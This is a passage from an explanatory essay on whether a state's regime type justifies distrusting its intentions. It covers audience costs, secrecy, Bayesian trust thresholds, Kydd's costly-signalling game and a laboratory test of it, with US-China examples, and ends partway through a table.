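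A strong state may also see more threats. Psychologists have found that people who feel powerful rely more on gut feeling and existing beliefs. In a July 2021 experiment, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour would soon have a nuclear bomb. All read that there was a 10% chance the neighbour would use it against them. Those who imagined leading a country much stronger than the neighbour still saw it as slightly more threatening than those whose country was equally strong. The effect was larger among people who had already said that other countries have aggressive intentions toward China.

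American records from the Cold War contain a similar pattern. In 300 volumes of official documents, most of them internal and dating from 1945 to 1988, words about Soviet, Chinese or Viet Cong hostility appear in contexts more like those of words about American strength than those of words about American weakness. At a National Security Council meeting in March 1970, for example, Nixon called the United States the strongest nation in the world, and a defence official warned that new Soviet weapons could endanger American cities and airfields.

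This is weak evidence that feeling strong makes officials afraid, because anyone who writes about a threat is likely to mention the forces that could counter it. The idea also fits the late 1980s poorly, when the American advantage grew while fear of the Soviet Union fell. But the Beijing experiment suggests how power and regime type could work together. If leaders of strong states rely more on their prior beliefs, and distrust of autocracies is one of those beliefs, growing power could make them more suspicious of an autocratic rival. The experiment did not vary regime type, so this remains a guess.

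Governments may also judge a rival by its leader rather than its regime type. In the conference paper *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, Fuhrmann (2015) examined countries that could enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. The same plants can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so outsiders have to guess their purpose. Among these countries, those led by former rebels were significantly more likely to become targets in military disputes. Fuhrmann infers that governments use a leader's background as a shortcut for judging intentions.

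Fuhrmann found no such relationship for three costly signals: saying publicly that the country will build a bomb, formally committing not to build one, and investing heavily in nuclear power. If states ignore the last two, reassurance is much harder than formal models suggest. But Fuhrmann measured disputes, not beliefs. Former rebels might behave more aggressively in office, in which case other governments would be reacting to their conduct. And governments under suspicion may be the most eager to sign treaties, which would make the treaties look less reassuring than they are.

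Fuhrmann also describes a secret State Department telegram from July 1972 stating that India had no current plans to develop nuclear weapons. India was already working toward the nuclear test it carried out in 1974. Seven months before the telegram, Nixon and Kissinger had been treating India as an aggressor. American officials could evidently suspect a democracy's aims on one issue and trust it too much on another, so a regime may not earn the same level of trust on every issue.

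### Which way causation ran

Regime type most clearly shaped the judgment of Jefferson's Republicans, who had distrusted the British monarchy for decades before the dispute over shipping. It probably also shaped the views of the Americans who welcomed British democracy in the 1880s, although shared ancestry may have made them more likely to notice that democracy. Palmerston is a weaker case, because British opinion about slavery limited what he could do but may not have changed what he thought.

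Wilson seems to have changed how he described the German state mostly because Germany had become a rival. Roosevelt formed his judgment in response to Hitler's conduct. In 1971, strategic interest determined how Nixon and Kissinger saw India, and India's democracy mattered to them mainly because other Americans cared about it.

Gorbachev's changes to the Soviet regime and his conduct abroad both gave Americans evidence of his intentions. American sceptics suspected that he wanted a few quiet years to repair the economy before competing again. Missile cuts and troop withdrawals could not rule this out, because a government that needed a rest would make them too. Domestic reform was better evidence, because a leader who only wanted a pause in the arms race had little reason to let newspapers attack the party or let voters remove its officials.

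## Whether regime type is a good guide to a rival's intentions

Americans who treated Soviet reforms as evidence of Gorbachev's aims assumed that a state's institutions are connected to how it behaves abroad. If that assumption is right, a careful observer should start out trusting autocracies less. Doing so is prejudice if the assumption is wrong, or if the observer exaggerates a small difference between autocracies and democracies.

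The argument that regime type is a good guide to a rival's intentions rests on four premises. In a democracy, opposition parties and journalists expose what the government intends, voters punish leaders who break public commitments, and courts and legislatures slow any breach. An autocracy can prepare a breach in secret. Most of the evidence for these premises comes from research on military threats, so it concerns resolve more than good intentions.

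### What open debate reveals

Schultz (1999) argues in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?* that a democratic government finds it hard to bluff. If the public does not want a war, opposition parties have a reason to say so, and foreign governments can hear them. If the opposition backs the government, foreign governments learn that the threat is serious.

A foreign government might instead doubt a democracy's threats and resist them, because a leader who starts a costly war may lose the next election. Schultz tested both predictions on military disputes between 1816 and 1980. In a typical dispute between two minor powers, the target had a 34% chance of responding with force if the state that started the dispute was a democracy, and a 43% chance if it was not. Being a major power instead of a minor one made about the same difference. But the effect of democracy was smaller, and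 no longer statistically significant, when Schultz included disputes from the two world wars.

Schultz also recognises that democracies might choose to start disputes with states that are likely to give in. The analysis controls for relative power and for the kind of change the initiator demanded, but leaders know things about their targets that are not in the data.

Even if Schultz is right, open debate should expose aggressive plans as well as peaceful ones. An observer can therefore expect stronger and earlier evidence of a democracy's intentions, but openness is no reason to assume the democracy is trustworthy before seeing that evidence.

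Democracies also differ in how much they reveal. Potter and Baum studied 35 years of military disputes and found that voters learn about foreign policy blunders only where the media reach them and the opposition is robust. Even established democracies can hide plans for an attack. In October 1956, Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed that Israel would invade Egypt and that Britain and France would then intervene, supposedly to separate the armies. They kept the plan from the United States, and British prime minister Anthony Eden later denied in Parliament that he had known Israel would attack.

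### Whether leaders pay for breaking their word

The theory of audience costs comes from Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). Fearon modelled a crisis as a contest in which each leader can attack, escalate or back down at any moment. Backing down damages a leader more at home the longer the public confrontation has lasted. The side with the stronger domestic audience is therefore less likely to back down, and Fearon expects that side to be the democracy.

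Schultz's model contains a simple version of the logic. If the target resists, the leader who made the threat fights when:

w > −a

Here *w* is what war is worth to the leader, and *a* is the audience cost of backing down. Suppose *w* is −0.5. If *a* is 0.2, the leader backs down, because losing 0.2 is better than losing 0.5. If *a* is 0.7, the same leader fights. The leader's aims are the same in both cases, but the higher audience cost makes the state more dangerous to its target. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) adds that higher audience costs encourage states to start disputes, because they can expect their opponents to give way.

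Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that elections are only one way to punish a leader. Senior officials in an autocracy can also do so if they can organise without the leader stopping them. For this risk to make the leader's threats credible abroad, foreign governments must be able to see that the leader is vulnerable. Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after winning over the KGB, the security service, and nearly all of them kept their own posts. Argentina's military junta ousted three of its leaders between 1976 and 1983.

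Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, found that the datasets researchers had used to show a democratic advantage contain few successful democratic threats. In about 27% of Schultz's cases, the state that started the dispute had not demanded any change. When Downes and Sechser used a dataset designed to cover coercive threats, democracies were no more successful than other states. These problems with the data also weaken Weeks's statistics, which come from the same kind of disputes as Schultz's.

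Leaders can also sometimes avoid the penalty. In *Is There a Trump Effect* (2019), American respondents punished a president less for backing down if the president called the retreat "in America's interest". Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard studied historical crises and found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

Audience costs can influence a rival only if the rival notices them. President John F. Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba on television in 1962, but historians have found little sign that Khrushchev took American domestic politics seriously. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) tested whether ordinary people notice audience costs. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 Americans to read about a dispute between the United States and "Country A" over an American military base.

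Takei and colleagues randomly varied whether Country A was a democracy or a dictatorship, and whether its leader threatened to remove the base by force or made no threat. They also varied Country A's location and military strength. Respondents first judged how likely Country A was to attack. They then learned that it had not attacked, and judged whether its people would approve of their leader.

| Effect of making a threat, in percentage points | Democracy | Dictatorship |
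|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents who thought an attack likely | +21.8 | +23.7 |
| Share who thought Country A's people would approve of their leader | −27.1 | −30.0 |

Respondents did notice audience costs, but they expected a dictator to face about the same costs as an elected leader. They also found the two leaders' threats about equally credible. The differences between the columns are not statistically significant, and each has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The experiment could therefore have missed a democratic advantage of up to 7 or 8 points, though probably not a much larger one.

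Reassurance depends on whether a state's promises of restraint are credible. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro explain in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a state making a threat must convince its target both that it will punish defiance and that it will show restraint if the target gives in. Audience costs help make promises of restraint credible only if leaders lose support for breaking them, and the evidence on this is mixed. Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it, and Quek reported a similar result in 2017. But in 2023, Takei and Paolino could not reproduce the finding by Levy and colleagues.

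Observers may also hold several beliefs about democracies at once. In *Democratic Reputations in Crises and War*, Renshon, Yarhi-Milo and Kertzer (2023) treat such beliefs as reputations of a regime type and argue that these cover more than resolve. For example, an observer could expect a democracy to avoid starting wars, to bluff rarely and to give up early if a war goes badly. Only the first expectation concerns the democracy's intentions.

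### Courts, legislatures and elections

An observer who is unsure what a democratic leader wants may still trust the country's institutions to keep an agreement in place. *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* (Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2025) describes the argument that the rule of law and several centres of power make a democracy's commitments harder to abandon, so other states should be more willing to cooperate with it.

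Fairley and colleagues examined which states belonged to international organisations between 1816 and 2023. Democracies belonged to more of them over the whole period, but this was true mainly in the 1940s and 1950s and from the 1970s to the 1990s, and generally not before 1945 or after 2000. Democracies had elections and checks on the executive throughout, so those institutions alone cannot have made them more cooperative. Membership is also only a rough guide to reliability, since a state can join an organisation and ignore its rules.

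Elections can undo agreements that courts and legislatures protect, because the winner may have campaigned against them. Donald Trump campaigned against the Iran nuclear deal before withdrawing the United States from it in 2018. A legislature also offers little protection if the agreement never needed its approval. The US Senate votes on treaties, but presidents make many other agreements on their own authority, and their successors can usually end them the same way.

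An autocrat who expects to rule for decades can offer more continuity, but if they change their mind, there may be nobody to stop them. The contrast between the United States and China on this point has also narrowed. V-Dem lowered its US score for 2025 partly because experts saw weaker limits on the executive, and this premise depends on foreign governments relying on those limits.

### What secrecy hides

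Secrecy is the best reason for treating autocracies differently, and it applies even if their intentions are no worse. Suppose that half of all democracies and half of all autocracies plan to cheat on an agreement. Journalists, legislators or whistleblowers would expose a cheating democracy 70% of the time, but a cheating autocracy only 20% of the time. An observer then looks for signs of cheating and finds none. If honest governments never produce such signs, the likelihood ratios are:

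democracy: 1 / 0.30 ≈ 3.3

autocracy: 1 / 0.80 = 1.25

The observer started with even odds that each government was honest, but having found nothing, should now put the chance at 77% for the democracy and 56% for the autocracy. The numbers are invented, but the democracy's figure will be higher whenever dishonesty is more likely to be exposed there, because finding nothing is then better evidence of honesty.

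Inspections can close this gap. If inspectors raised the chance of catching a cheating autocracy to 70%, a clean result would justify the same 77% confidence that it was complying. Secrecy should therefore reduce trust less where outsiders can check, as with missile bases that satellites can see, than where they can't easily do so, as with research inside a building.

Secrecy in itself is much weaker evidence of hostile plans. Autocrats also use it to keep their own citizens from learning about economic failures or quarrels among officials, so a trustworthy autocracy may be nearly as secretive as an untrustworthy one.

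### Personalist and party-led governments

Autocracies differ in who can restrain the leader. In a personalist regime, such as Iraq under Saddam Hussein or North Korea under Kim Il Sung, one person controls the security services and decides who gets high office, so officials who object risk their careers or their lives. In a party-led regime (often called single-party), such as the Soviet Union after Stalin, a party controls most access to power and has some influence over policy.

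Weeks used these differences to re-examine disputes from 1946 to 1999. The table gives the estimated chance that the target responded with force.

| Regime that started the dispute | Chance of a forceful response |
|---|---|
| Established democracy | about 27% |
| Single-party regime | about 27% |
| Monarchy in which the ruling family governs together | about 27% |
| Military regime | about 37% |
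| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

Democracies appeared to have an advantage over autocracies largely because personalist and unstable regimes were grouped with other autocracies. New democracies did almost as badly as personalist regimes, perhaps because foreigners could not yet tell whether voters or courts would hold the leader to account. These figures measure the credibility of threats, and they have the limits that Downes and Sechser identified.

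Evidence from treaties bears more directly on trust. Chyzh (2014) compared how readily different regimes sign international agreements and how well they comply, and found little or no difference between democracies and most autocracies. The exception was the "boss", a personalist leader who rules through a party. Bosses were more likely than democracies to sign agreements but less likely to comply with them. Other governments also complied less often when their partner was a boss, so some of the bosses' failures to comply may have started with their partners, or with each side expecting the other to cheat.

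Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez drew a similar distinction in a 2014 article on cooperation by autocracies. They argue that accountable leaders, policies that are hard to reverse and greater openness encourage cooperation in autocracies as well as democracies. They found that single-party regimes, which tend to have more of these features than personalist ones, cooperated more.

In research on conflict, party-led regimes also have a better record than the word "autocracy" suggests. Perry (2021), in *Credible Autocracies*, finds that regimes with a dominant party come into conflict with each other about as often as democracies do. *Ballots and Blackmail* finds that democracies make fewer military threats against each other than other pairs of states do. Neither result applies directly to a mixed pair like the United States and China. Schultz notes that most researchers do not consider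 democracies less prone to war overall.

This record justifies extra caution about promises from personalist governments. It gives little or no reason to discount promises from party-led governments, though outsiders may need more inspection to detect a breach. An established democracy is easier to observe, but its partners should not assume that an agreement will outlast the government that signed it.

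China is hard to place in this scheme. The Communist Party still controls access to office, and its leaders shared power to a considerable extent in the decades after Mao. But China abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018 under Xi Jinping, who has also removed many senior officials and generals. If China is still party-led, its regime type gives other governments little reason to expect it to break a treaty, but they have more reason to worry if it has become personalist. An observer who knows only that China is an autocracy cannot tell which case applies.

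### From an average to a particular state

Suppose that 90% of democracies and 80% of autocracies are trustworthy on arms agreements. An observer who knows only a state's regime type should trust an autocracy somewhat less than a democracy, at starting odds of 4 to 1 rather than 9 to 1. But assuming that every autocracy will cheat would be wrong in four out of five cases.

Now suppose that the state has made eight earlier commitments and that outsiders know whether it kept them. A trustworthy state keeps each commitment 95% of the time and an untrustworthy state 70% of the time. The likelihood ratios for two possible records are:

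kept all eight: (0.95 / 0.70)⁸ ≈ 11.5

kept six, broke two: (0.95 / 0.70)⁶ × (0.05 / 0.30)² ≈ 0.17

Multiplying the prior odds by these ratios and converting the results to probabilities gives:

| Probability that the state is trustworthy | Regime type only | Kept all eight | Broke two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 90% | 99% | 61% |
| Autocracy | 80% | 98% | 41% |

With a clean record, the gap between the regimes shrinks from 10 points to about 1. The autocracy that kept every commitment deserves far more trust than the democracy that broke two. Regime type still matters when the record is mixed. The gap is then about 20 points, because the other evidence is inconclusive and the starting point counts for more.

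The calculation treats the eight commitments as independent tests of the same thing. But a patient, hostile government might keep seven minor promises so that others will trust it with an important one. Its clean record would then justify a ratio far below 11.5, as would a democracy's if its leaders were equally patient. Keeping commitments that were tempting to break is therefore better evidence than keeping a long list of easy ones.

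An observer also has to choose which group's average to start from. China is an autocracy, but it is also a nuclear power, a major trading state and a rival of the United States, and each of these groups may have a different record of keeping agreements. The studies counted disputes, threats and treaties, which are only indirect evidence of intentions. None measured how many states in any such group are trustworthy, so nobody yet has real figures to replace the 90% and 80%.

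## How strong a signal a given prior demands

A government that distrusts a rival, for good reasons or bad, still has to decide how much evidence would change its policy. In his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled this problem as a game between two states. Each state knows whether it is trustworthy but has only a prior about the other. Kydd concluded that two trustworthy states can always find a way to reassure each other, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested that conclusion in a laboratory. In a security dilemma, states that mean each other no harm compete out of fear and end up in conflict.

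In each round of the game, both states choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting could mean building missiles while the other side dismantles its own. Yoder and Haynes give these payoffs:

| Outcome | Payoff to a trustworthy state | Payoff to an untrustworthy state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
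| The other exploits its cooperation | −1 | −1 |

The two types differ only in the top two rows, and both lose the same amount when exploited. An untrustworthy state earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so in a single round it always defects. A trustworthy state does best by matching the other's move, so its choice depends on how much it trusts the other.

### The trust threshold

Let *p* be the probability a trustworthy state gives to its rival being trustworthy too, and suppose that a trustworthy rival would cooperate. The expected payoffs in a single round are:

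cooperate: 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

defect: 1p + 0(1 − p) = p

Cooperating is better when 3p − 1 is greater than p, which is true when p is above 0.5. The trust threshold for these payoffs is therefore 0.5.

The assumption that a trustworthy rival would cooperate matters because a rival that expects defection will also defect, however good its intentions. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that the game always has an outcome in which everyone defects in both rounds. Like Kydd, they set this outcome aside as unrealistic for states that trust each other enough to do better, but it is harder to dismiss for governments with a long history of hostility.

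An observer whose prior is below the threshold needs evidence to get over it. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives the amount:

required likelihood ratio = threshold odds / prior odds

A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1. A prior of 0.3 corresponds to odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, so the observer needs a signal with a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.43, or about 2.3, to reach the threshold. With a prior of 0.1, the observer needs a ratio of 9.

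The threshold rises when being exploited would do more damage. If a trustworthy state gains 1 by returning cooperation instead of exploiting it, and loses *L* by being exploited, then:

threshold = L / (1 + L)

The threshold is 0.5 when L = 1, as before, and 0.9 when L = 9. Doubling every payoff in the table would not change the threshold, so a more important issue requires more trust only if the possible loss is larger relative to the possible gain, as when a state that misjudges its rival could lose its ability to defend itself.

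| Prior | Ratio needed for a threshold of 0.5 | Ratio needed for a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 81 |

A ratio of 2.3 is modest, and an act that 70% of trustworthy states and 30% of untrustworthy ones would take is enough to reach it. A ratio of 81 requires an act that, for example, 81% of trustworthy states but only 1% of untrustworthy ones would take, and few diplomatic acts separate governments that cleanly. Several weaker signals could also reach 81, since the ratios of independent signals multiply. Four signals with a ratio of 3 each would be enough, because 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. But a government that is faking one concession is probably faking the others too, so the signals may not be independent.

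### How large the first step should be

An observer can use these ratios to work out how much evidence to ask for, but not which acts would supply it. Kydd addresses this by having the states play the game twice, first over a smaller or larger issue and then, after seeing what the other did, over the main one. Let α be the importance of the first issue relative to the main one, so that every first-round payoff is multiplied by α. Both sides start with the same prior, *t*.

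Suppose that trustworthy states cooperate in the first round, untrustworthy ones defect, and trustworthy states cooperate in the second round only with a rival that cooperated in the first. Cooperating in the first round would then prove that a state is trustworthy. This pattern holds only if an untrustworthy state does not want to cooperate in the first round to appear trustworthy, and a trustworthy state is willing to risk cooperating with a rival that may defect.

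An untrustworthy state that fakes cooperation loses α in the first round. Against a trustworthy rival it gets α when it could have had 2α by exploiting, and against an untrustworthy rival it gets −α when it could have had 0. In return, it can exploit a trustworthy rival in the second round, which is worth 2. The rival is trustworthy with probability t, so the expected gain is 2t. Faking leaves the state worse off if α is greater than 2t.

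A trustworthy state faces a better gamble. It too loses α if the rival is untrustworthy, but if the rival is trustworthy it gains α, because it prefers mutual cooperation to exploitation. Its expected cost is therefore α(1 − t) − αt, or α(1 − 2t). In return it has the same probability, t, of a second round of mutual cooperation worth 2. The risk is worth taking if α(1 − 2t) is less than 2t. Putting the two conditions together, for a prior below 0.5:

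2t < α < 2t / (1 − 2t)

| Shared prior (t) | Smallest first step that works | Largest first step that works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Suppose the main issue is worth $100 billion. At a prior of 0.3, the first step has to be worth between $60 billion and $150 billion. At a prior of 0.1, it has to be worth between $20 billion and $25 billion. Kydd is right that some first step always works, but distrust makes that step smaller and leaves much less room for error in choosing its size.

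Deeper distrust calls for stronger evidence but a smaller step, because a faker gains only if its victim turns out to be trustworthy. When both sides think this unlikely, the expected gain is small, so a small sacrifice is enough to deter faking. The range of steps that can distinguish the two types narrows because a trustworthy state that expects to be exploited faces nearly the same gamble as an untrustworthy one. At a prior of 0.1, an untrustworthy state loses α by taking the first step and a trustworthy one loses 0.8α, so their incentives differ little.

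A larger loss from exploitation narrows the range further. If the loss is 9 instead of 1, as when the threshold is 0.9, the range at a prior of 0.3 shrinks from 0.6–1.5 to about 0.09–0.10. Governments would then have to judge the value of a concession to within about 10%, and agree on that value, before they had any trust in each other.

If the first step is larger than this range allows, trustworthy states refuse it, and both sides defect in both rounds. If it is smaller, untrustworthy states sometimes take it too, so cooperation gives the rival some evidence of trustworthiness but not certainty. When the prior is high, such as t at two-thirds, a trustworthy state is willing to cooperate on the main issue even without good evidence, so an untrustworthy one has a strong incentive to cooperate until then. Only a first step worth more than 1.33 times the main issue would expose it.

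The two sides may also trust each other to different degrees, as the American and Chinese publics probably do. Yoder and Haynes report that Kydd's conclusions still hold in this case. The sizes of the steps change, however, because each state's range depends on its own trust in the other, which determines how likely its cooperation is to be exploited. If one state's prior is 0.3 and the other's is 0.1, their ranges are 0.6–1.5 and 0.2–0.25. These don't overlap, so a swap of equally important concessions would fail, and the less trusting state would have to be asked for less.

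### What a difference in regime type could do

The survey experiments give a rough idea of how much a regime label might change these numbers. In the data from Tomz and Weeks, 52% of respondents expected nuclear threats from the autocracy and 38% expected them from the democracy. Those are odds of 1.08 (0.52 / 0.48) and 0.61 (0.38 / 0.62), a ratio of about 1.8. If a single observer's odds of trusting a rival differed by that much, the autocracy would need a signal 1.8 times as strong as the democracy's to reach the same level of trust.

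That is a big assumption, because shares of respondents are not probabilities. The 52% could all be certain that the threats were coming, or all think them only slightly more likely than not. Making nuclear threats is also not the same as being untrustworthy. The 1.8 therefore only illustrates the method.

Even so, the illustration shows that suspicion based on regime type is most damaging between states that already have other reasons to distrust each other. Suppose the observer would give a democratic rival a prior of 0.5. The same rival as an autocracy gets odds of 1 / 1.8, a prior of about 0.36, and the range for the first step is still wide, at roughly 0.7 to 2.5. If years of disputes have already reduced the democratic rival's prior to 0.2, the autocracy's prior is about 0.12. The range is then 0.24–0.32 for the autocracy, less than a third as wide as the democracy's range of 0.40–0.67.

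### The game in a laboratory

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates at Purdue University, play Kydd's game for money. A computer paired them at random and told each player whether they had the payoffs of a trustworthy or an untrustworthy state. It also told them the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. In the second round, a trustworthy player earned $1 for mutual cooperation, 67 cents for exploiting, 33 cents for mutual defection and nothing for being exploited. The first-round stakes varied from 0.2 to 2 times those amounts. Between rounds, players guessed their partner's type and said how confident they were. A correct guess earned 50 cents. The sessions had between 24 and 43 games each and produced 8,046 observations in total.

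The experiment did not label partners as democracies or autocracies. Players saw the prior only as a number on a screen, so the experiment shows the effect of a low prior without the associations that the word "autocracy" brings.

Signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Players of both types cooperated less in the first round as the stakes rose, but untrustworthy players stopped cooperating at lower stakes. Trustworthy players accounted for less than 60% of first-round cooperation at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. If half of all players were trustworthy, those figures imply likelihood ratios of roughly 1.5 and 5.5, although this estimate combines games with different priors. The stronger signal would lift an observer with a prior of 0.3 over a threshold of 0.5, but not one with a prior of 0.1. Players' trust also rose more after a partner had cooperated at higher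 stakes. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were intermediate, because cooperation was then both fairly common and fairly convincing.

Players cooperated far less than the model predicted. Under 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and prior, two trustworthy players should always have cooperated in the second round. Averaged over the three priors, the highest rate at which both cooperated was just over 40%. With a prior of two-thirds, the highest rate was 54%. These rates understate individual players' willingness to cooperate, because they count only pairs in which both did. If the two chose independently, a rate of 54% means that each cooperated about 73% of the time.

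Low initial trust also reduced cooperation more than the model predicts. With a prior of one-third, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time even at intermediate stakes. Some of this is consistent with the model, because the range of workable first steps is narrower at that prior. But when the two rounds were equally important (α = 1), cooperation was still much rarer at the lowest prior than at the highest, although the model predicts full cooperation at all three.

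In games where cooperating in the first round would have earned them more, given how other players actually behaved, trustworthy players still defected 43.4% of the time. At a prior of two-thirds and stakes of 0.6, for example, a trustworthy player could expect to earn $0.91 by cooperating at first and $0.65 by defecting. Yoder and Haynes accept that some players may have disliked risk, but the defectors also drew worse conclusions from the same evidence. When a partner cooperated, their trust rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for those who had cooperated themselves, and they guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79%.

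Students playing for a dollar do not represent a cabinet well. Yoder and Haynes suggest that officials may reason more carefully, in which case real governments would cooperate more than the students did. But officials also have much more to lose, and they don't know the exact payoffs or the true share of trustworthy states. Two governments may disagree about both, so neither can calculate the right first step as the students could. The finding that signals work in the predicted direction is therefore more likely to hold in diplomacy than any of the percentages.

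### The offensive realist objection

Offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer would not have expected reassurance to work. They argue that governments can never be confident of each other's intentions and that no higher authority will rescue a state that guesses wrong, so a prudent government assumes the worst and competes for power. In Bayesian terms, it acts as if the prior odds that its rival is benign were zero, which no likelihood ratio can raise.

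Offensive realists' objection to costly signals is known as the Goldilocks problem. A frightened state won't make a concession risky enough to convince its rival, and the concessions it considers safe enough to make are ones a hostile state would make too. Offensive realists say that conditions rarely, if ever, allow a concession to be both convincing and safe enough to make.

Kydd's model counters the claim that such a middle ground cannot exist. Offensive realists usually assume that states are rational, and a rational state can't ignore an act that a hostile rival would have been less likely to take than a peaceful one. Yoder and Haynes therefore call offensive realism incoherent as a theory of rational states. A 2013 model by Avidit Acharya and Kristopher Ramsay appears to support offensive realism, but the states in that model can only talk, which a hostile state can do as easily as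 a peaceful one.

The claim that the middle ground is hard to find in practice holds up much better. At a prior of 0.1, a concession has to be worth between 20% and 25% of the main issue, and governments have no way to measure that. Real negotiators can take more than two steps, so they have chances to correct a bad first guess. But a concession that is too small may look like a trick, and refusing one that is too large may look hostile.

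The laboratory results support offensive realism only as a description of how some people behave. Although all the players faced the same incentives, only some assumed the worst. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking comes from individuals and their societies, not from the international system. This fits the Reagan administration, in which Caspar Weinberger continued to assume the worst about the Soviet Union after Reagan had stopped. It also fits the survey evidence better than the strict theory does, because people who assumed the worst about every state would not care whether a rival was a democracy.

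Yoder and Haynes also see worst-case thinking in Donald Trump's first administration, which was highly confident that China was hostile while experts disagreed. But officials might have based that confidence on evidence of China's actions rather than on a worst-case assumption.

### Why resolve is easier to signal

Rival states also signal resolve, the opposite of reassurance. In coercive bargaining, a state tries to win a disputed asset by convincing the other side that it would fight for it. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, asks why scholars readily accept that states can demonstrate resolve but doubt that they can demonstrate good intentions. Part of the answer is that changes in power affect the two kinds of signal differently.

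A rising state with hostile aims has good reason to behave well while it is weak, because a stronger rival might otherwise try to stop its rise. Its good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of what it will do later. Yoder argues that this is why American observers found China so hard to read in the early 2000s. China was cooperating with US-led institutions, but a hostile China would have done the same to protect its economic growth. A rising state's threats are better evidence of its intentions. A state willing to fight now will be at least as willing once it is stronger, while one that is bluffing would do better to back down and wait.

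In Kydd's game, growing power could undo a signal much more easily when the prior is low. In the version above, an untrustworthy state gains 2 from exploiting a trustworthy rival in the second round. If it expects to be stronger by then, it might gain more, which makes faking trustworthiness in the first round more tempting. If the other payoffs stay the same, the gain would have to rise to 5 at a prior of 0.3 before no first step could separate trustworthy states from untrustworthy ones. At a prior of 0.1, it would only have to rise to 2.5.

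An honest government also gives up more when it reassures a rival than when it threatens one. A leader who intends to fight loses nothing by publicly committing to it, because the penalty applies only to leaders who back down. Weapons bought to show resolve are also useful if war comes. But a government that cuts its forces to show good intentions becomes weaker against everyone, including third parties that have promised nothing in return. If China scrapped missiles to reassure the United States, for instance, it would also have fewer to deter India.

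Voters' ability to punish a leader for breaking a public promise, which is supposed to make a democracy's word reliable, may add more credibility to its threats than to its assurances. Yoder points out that a hawkish public is unlikely to punish a leader for going back on a concession to an adversary, and experiments on public promises of restraint have had mixed results.

A rival may also misjudge which issue a signal is about. Yoder gives the example of China's claims in the South China Sea, which might be motivated by natural resources, national identity, regional military power or control of shipping. The United States has little reason to mind the first two motives but strong reason to mind the last two. A China that wanted to control shipping would have an incentive to claim it cared about national identity, so the United States cannot take that explanation as proof. Nazi Germany used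 this tactic in the 1930s, when it presented its expansion as an effort to reunite ethnic Germans.

In bargaining, governments have less reason to disguise what they want, because a state that admits it cares more about one issue than another is more likely to get its way on the one it values more. Yoder cites the United States in the 1960s, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable by acknowledging that it would back down over Czechoslovakia.

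This ambiguity can hurt a trustworthy state as well as protect an untrustworthy one. In the late nineteenth century, the United States quarrelled repeatedly with Britain over the Western Hemisphere, although the two countries' wider aims were largely compatible. Those quarrels poorly predicted how the United States would treat British interests elsewhere once it had got its way there. Yoder thinks the same could be true of China, whose disputes in East Asia may or may not reflect its aims for the rest of the world.

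None of these difficulties depends on regime type. A rising democracy would also have reason to behave well until it was strong, and its neighbours could mistake its motives. But secrecy probably makes an autocracy's motives harder to read, because outsiders can't follow a debate in the press or the legislature about what a policy is for.

Yoder bases the comparison on theory and historical examples and does not count how often each kind of signal succeeds. Yoder points out that two governments can bargain over one issue while reassurance is still possible on another. The United States, for example, bargains with China over Taiwan but is unsure of China's aims for the world economy. Yoder argues that China has moved from reassurance toward bargaining, and that it has dropped its policy of hiding its capabilities and biding its time and now openly stresses its willingness to fight for Taiwan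 and its claims at sea. If so, a prior based on China's recent threats may be too low, because a bargaining state has an incentive to exaggerate how much its aims conflict with its rival's.

Yoder does not rule out reassurance and mentions two ways a declining power could make a rising rival's signals more informative. It could withdraw from a region, which would remove a constraint on the rival and show how it acts without it. It could also maintain limited containment however the rival behaves. A hostile state would then gain less by pretending to be friendly, since it would face some opposition anyway. But a trustworthy rival would face the same opposition and might take it as evidence that the declining power was hostile.

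## Why distrustful observers discount reassurance

Kydd's model assumes that both governments know how much evidence a concession provides. In practice they may disagree. An observer who is still suspicious after a rival's concession may have trusted the rival so little beforehand that one act could not provide enough evidence, or may have treated the act as weaker evidence than it was. The rival needs to know which, because a stronger signal can persuade an observer who started with little trust but may do nothing for one who sees every concession as a trick.

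Adding one number to Bayes' rule shows the difference. Let *d* be the share of a signal's weight that the observer counts:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)ᵈ

When *d* is 1, this is the ordinary rule. When *d* is 0.5, the observer takes the square root of the ratio, so a ratio of 9 counts as 3. When *d* is 0, the observer ignores the signal, and when *d* is negative, a friendly act makes the observer more suspicious. The table shows how four observers respond to independent signals that each have a true ratio of 9.

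| Observer | Prior | After one signal | After two signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided, counts signals in full | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
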